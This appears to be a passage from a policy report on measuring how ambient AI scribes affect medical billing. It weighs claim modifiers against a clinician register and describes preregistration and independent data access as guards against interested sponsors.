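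Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University has a parallel $55,000 grant, described in the NIHCM Foundation's *Ambient AI Documentation and Billing Intensity*. His team is combining a physician survey with commercial insurance claims. The survey should identify doctors who use ambient AI even if their employers never announced it, though doctors may misremember when they started.

### Marking AI use on claims

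Payers could remove much of the guesswork about where AI is used by requiring providers to report it. Medicare, for example, could require a billing modifier, like those for telehealth visits, on every claim whose note an AI scribe drafted.

One objection to the marker is the cost of staff time. CMS received 64 million claims from physicians and other suppliers for July 2023, or about 770 million a year at that rate. If staff spent five seconds on each claim, they would spend about 1.1 million hours a year filling in the marker. Software could do it at almost no cost, because the electronic record already stores where the note came from, but small practices whose scribe isn't connected to their billing system would have to do it by hand.

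Providers would also have good reason to worry about how payers might use the marker. In 2020 Medicare began requiring therapy practices to mark services provided by therapy assistants, and since 2022 it has paid 15% less for them. Clinics that expected a similar cut for using AI would be tempted to leave the marker off. If the clinics with the largest gains from AI did so most often, the data would understate its effect. Patients might also object, because insurers could infer from a marked claim that a recording of the visit may exist.

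A register of clinicians would be cheaper than marking claims. Each health system would report once a quarter which clinicians had an AI scribe, which product and version it was, and the share of visits they used it for. The Cleveland Clinic would send about 4,800 rows a quarter instead of marking millions of claims. The register would contain no patient data, and CMS could link it to claims by clinician.

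Vendors would probably call their customer lists trade secrets. That claim is weak for product names and launch dates, which vendors and hospitals often announce themselves, but stronger for versions and settings, such as whether a hospital has switched on code suggestions. CMS could keep those details in its secure centre, where researchers can analyse them but take out only aggregate results. A register would still depend on honest reporting, so CMS would have to audit some entries against vendors' logs.

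Insurers would need to report as well, with a start date for each tool and each kind of decision.

### Guarding against interested sponsors

Most of the organisations that hold good data have a stake in the answer. Two safeguards help, and a study needs both.

Preregistration means publishing a study's plan, including its outcomes, comparison group, baseline and method, before seeing the results. It matters because reasonable choices can give very different answers. In the three-group clinic example, the same payments produced estimated effects of $0, $4, $6 or $6.67, depending on the method and on whether the never-adopters were included. A sponsor who ran all four analyses could publish the one it preferred. In March 2026, the Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association measured the rise in coding against a 2022–23 baseline, but in September it used 2023. There may be a good reason for the change,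 but a registered plan would have fixed the baseline in advance.

Preregistration is weaker with old insurance claims, because researchers may already have looked at them. CMS hasn't yet released the 2025 records for Medicare Advantage, so a team could register its plan now and prove that the plan predates the data's release.

Independent access means outside researchers get the raw data, run the analysis and can publish whatever they find. The software company in the coding study supplied data and took no part in the analysis or writing. Insurers and hospitals could do the same by sending claims and usage logs, respectively, to a university, which would match them without showing either side the other's records.

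Researchers also need to disclose funding and personal ties so that readers can take them into account, but readers can check a result only if they have access to the data. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* lists no vendor among the funders of the five-centre scribe study. The study's lead author, Lisa Rotenstein, disclosed a seat on the AI advisory board of Augmedix, which sells scribes.

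Medicare's rules help prevent sponsors from burying results they dislike. CMS approves data agreements for one year at a time, and ResDAC's *CMS' Extension Request Form Requirement* explains that researchers who want an extension must send links to their publications or their plans to publish. Vendors and health systems have no such duty for their own data. For example, the Cleveland Clinic and its vendor, Ambience, agreed to monitor financial indicators together, but their joint paper on the rollout reports usage and satisfaction scores and not what happened to billing.
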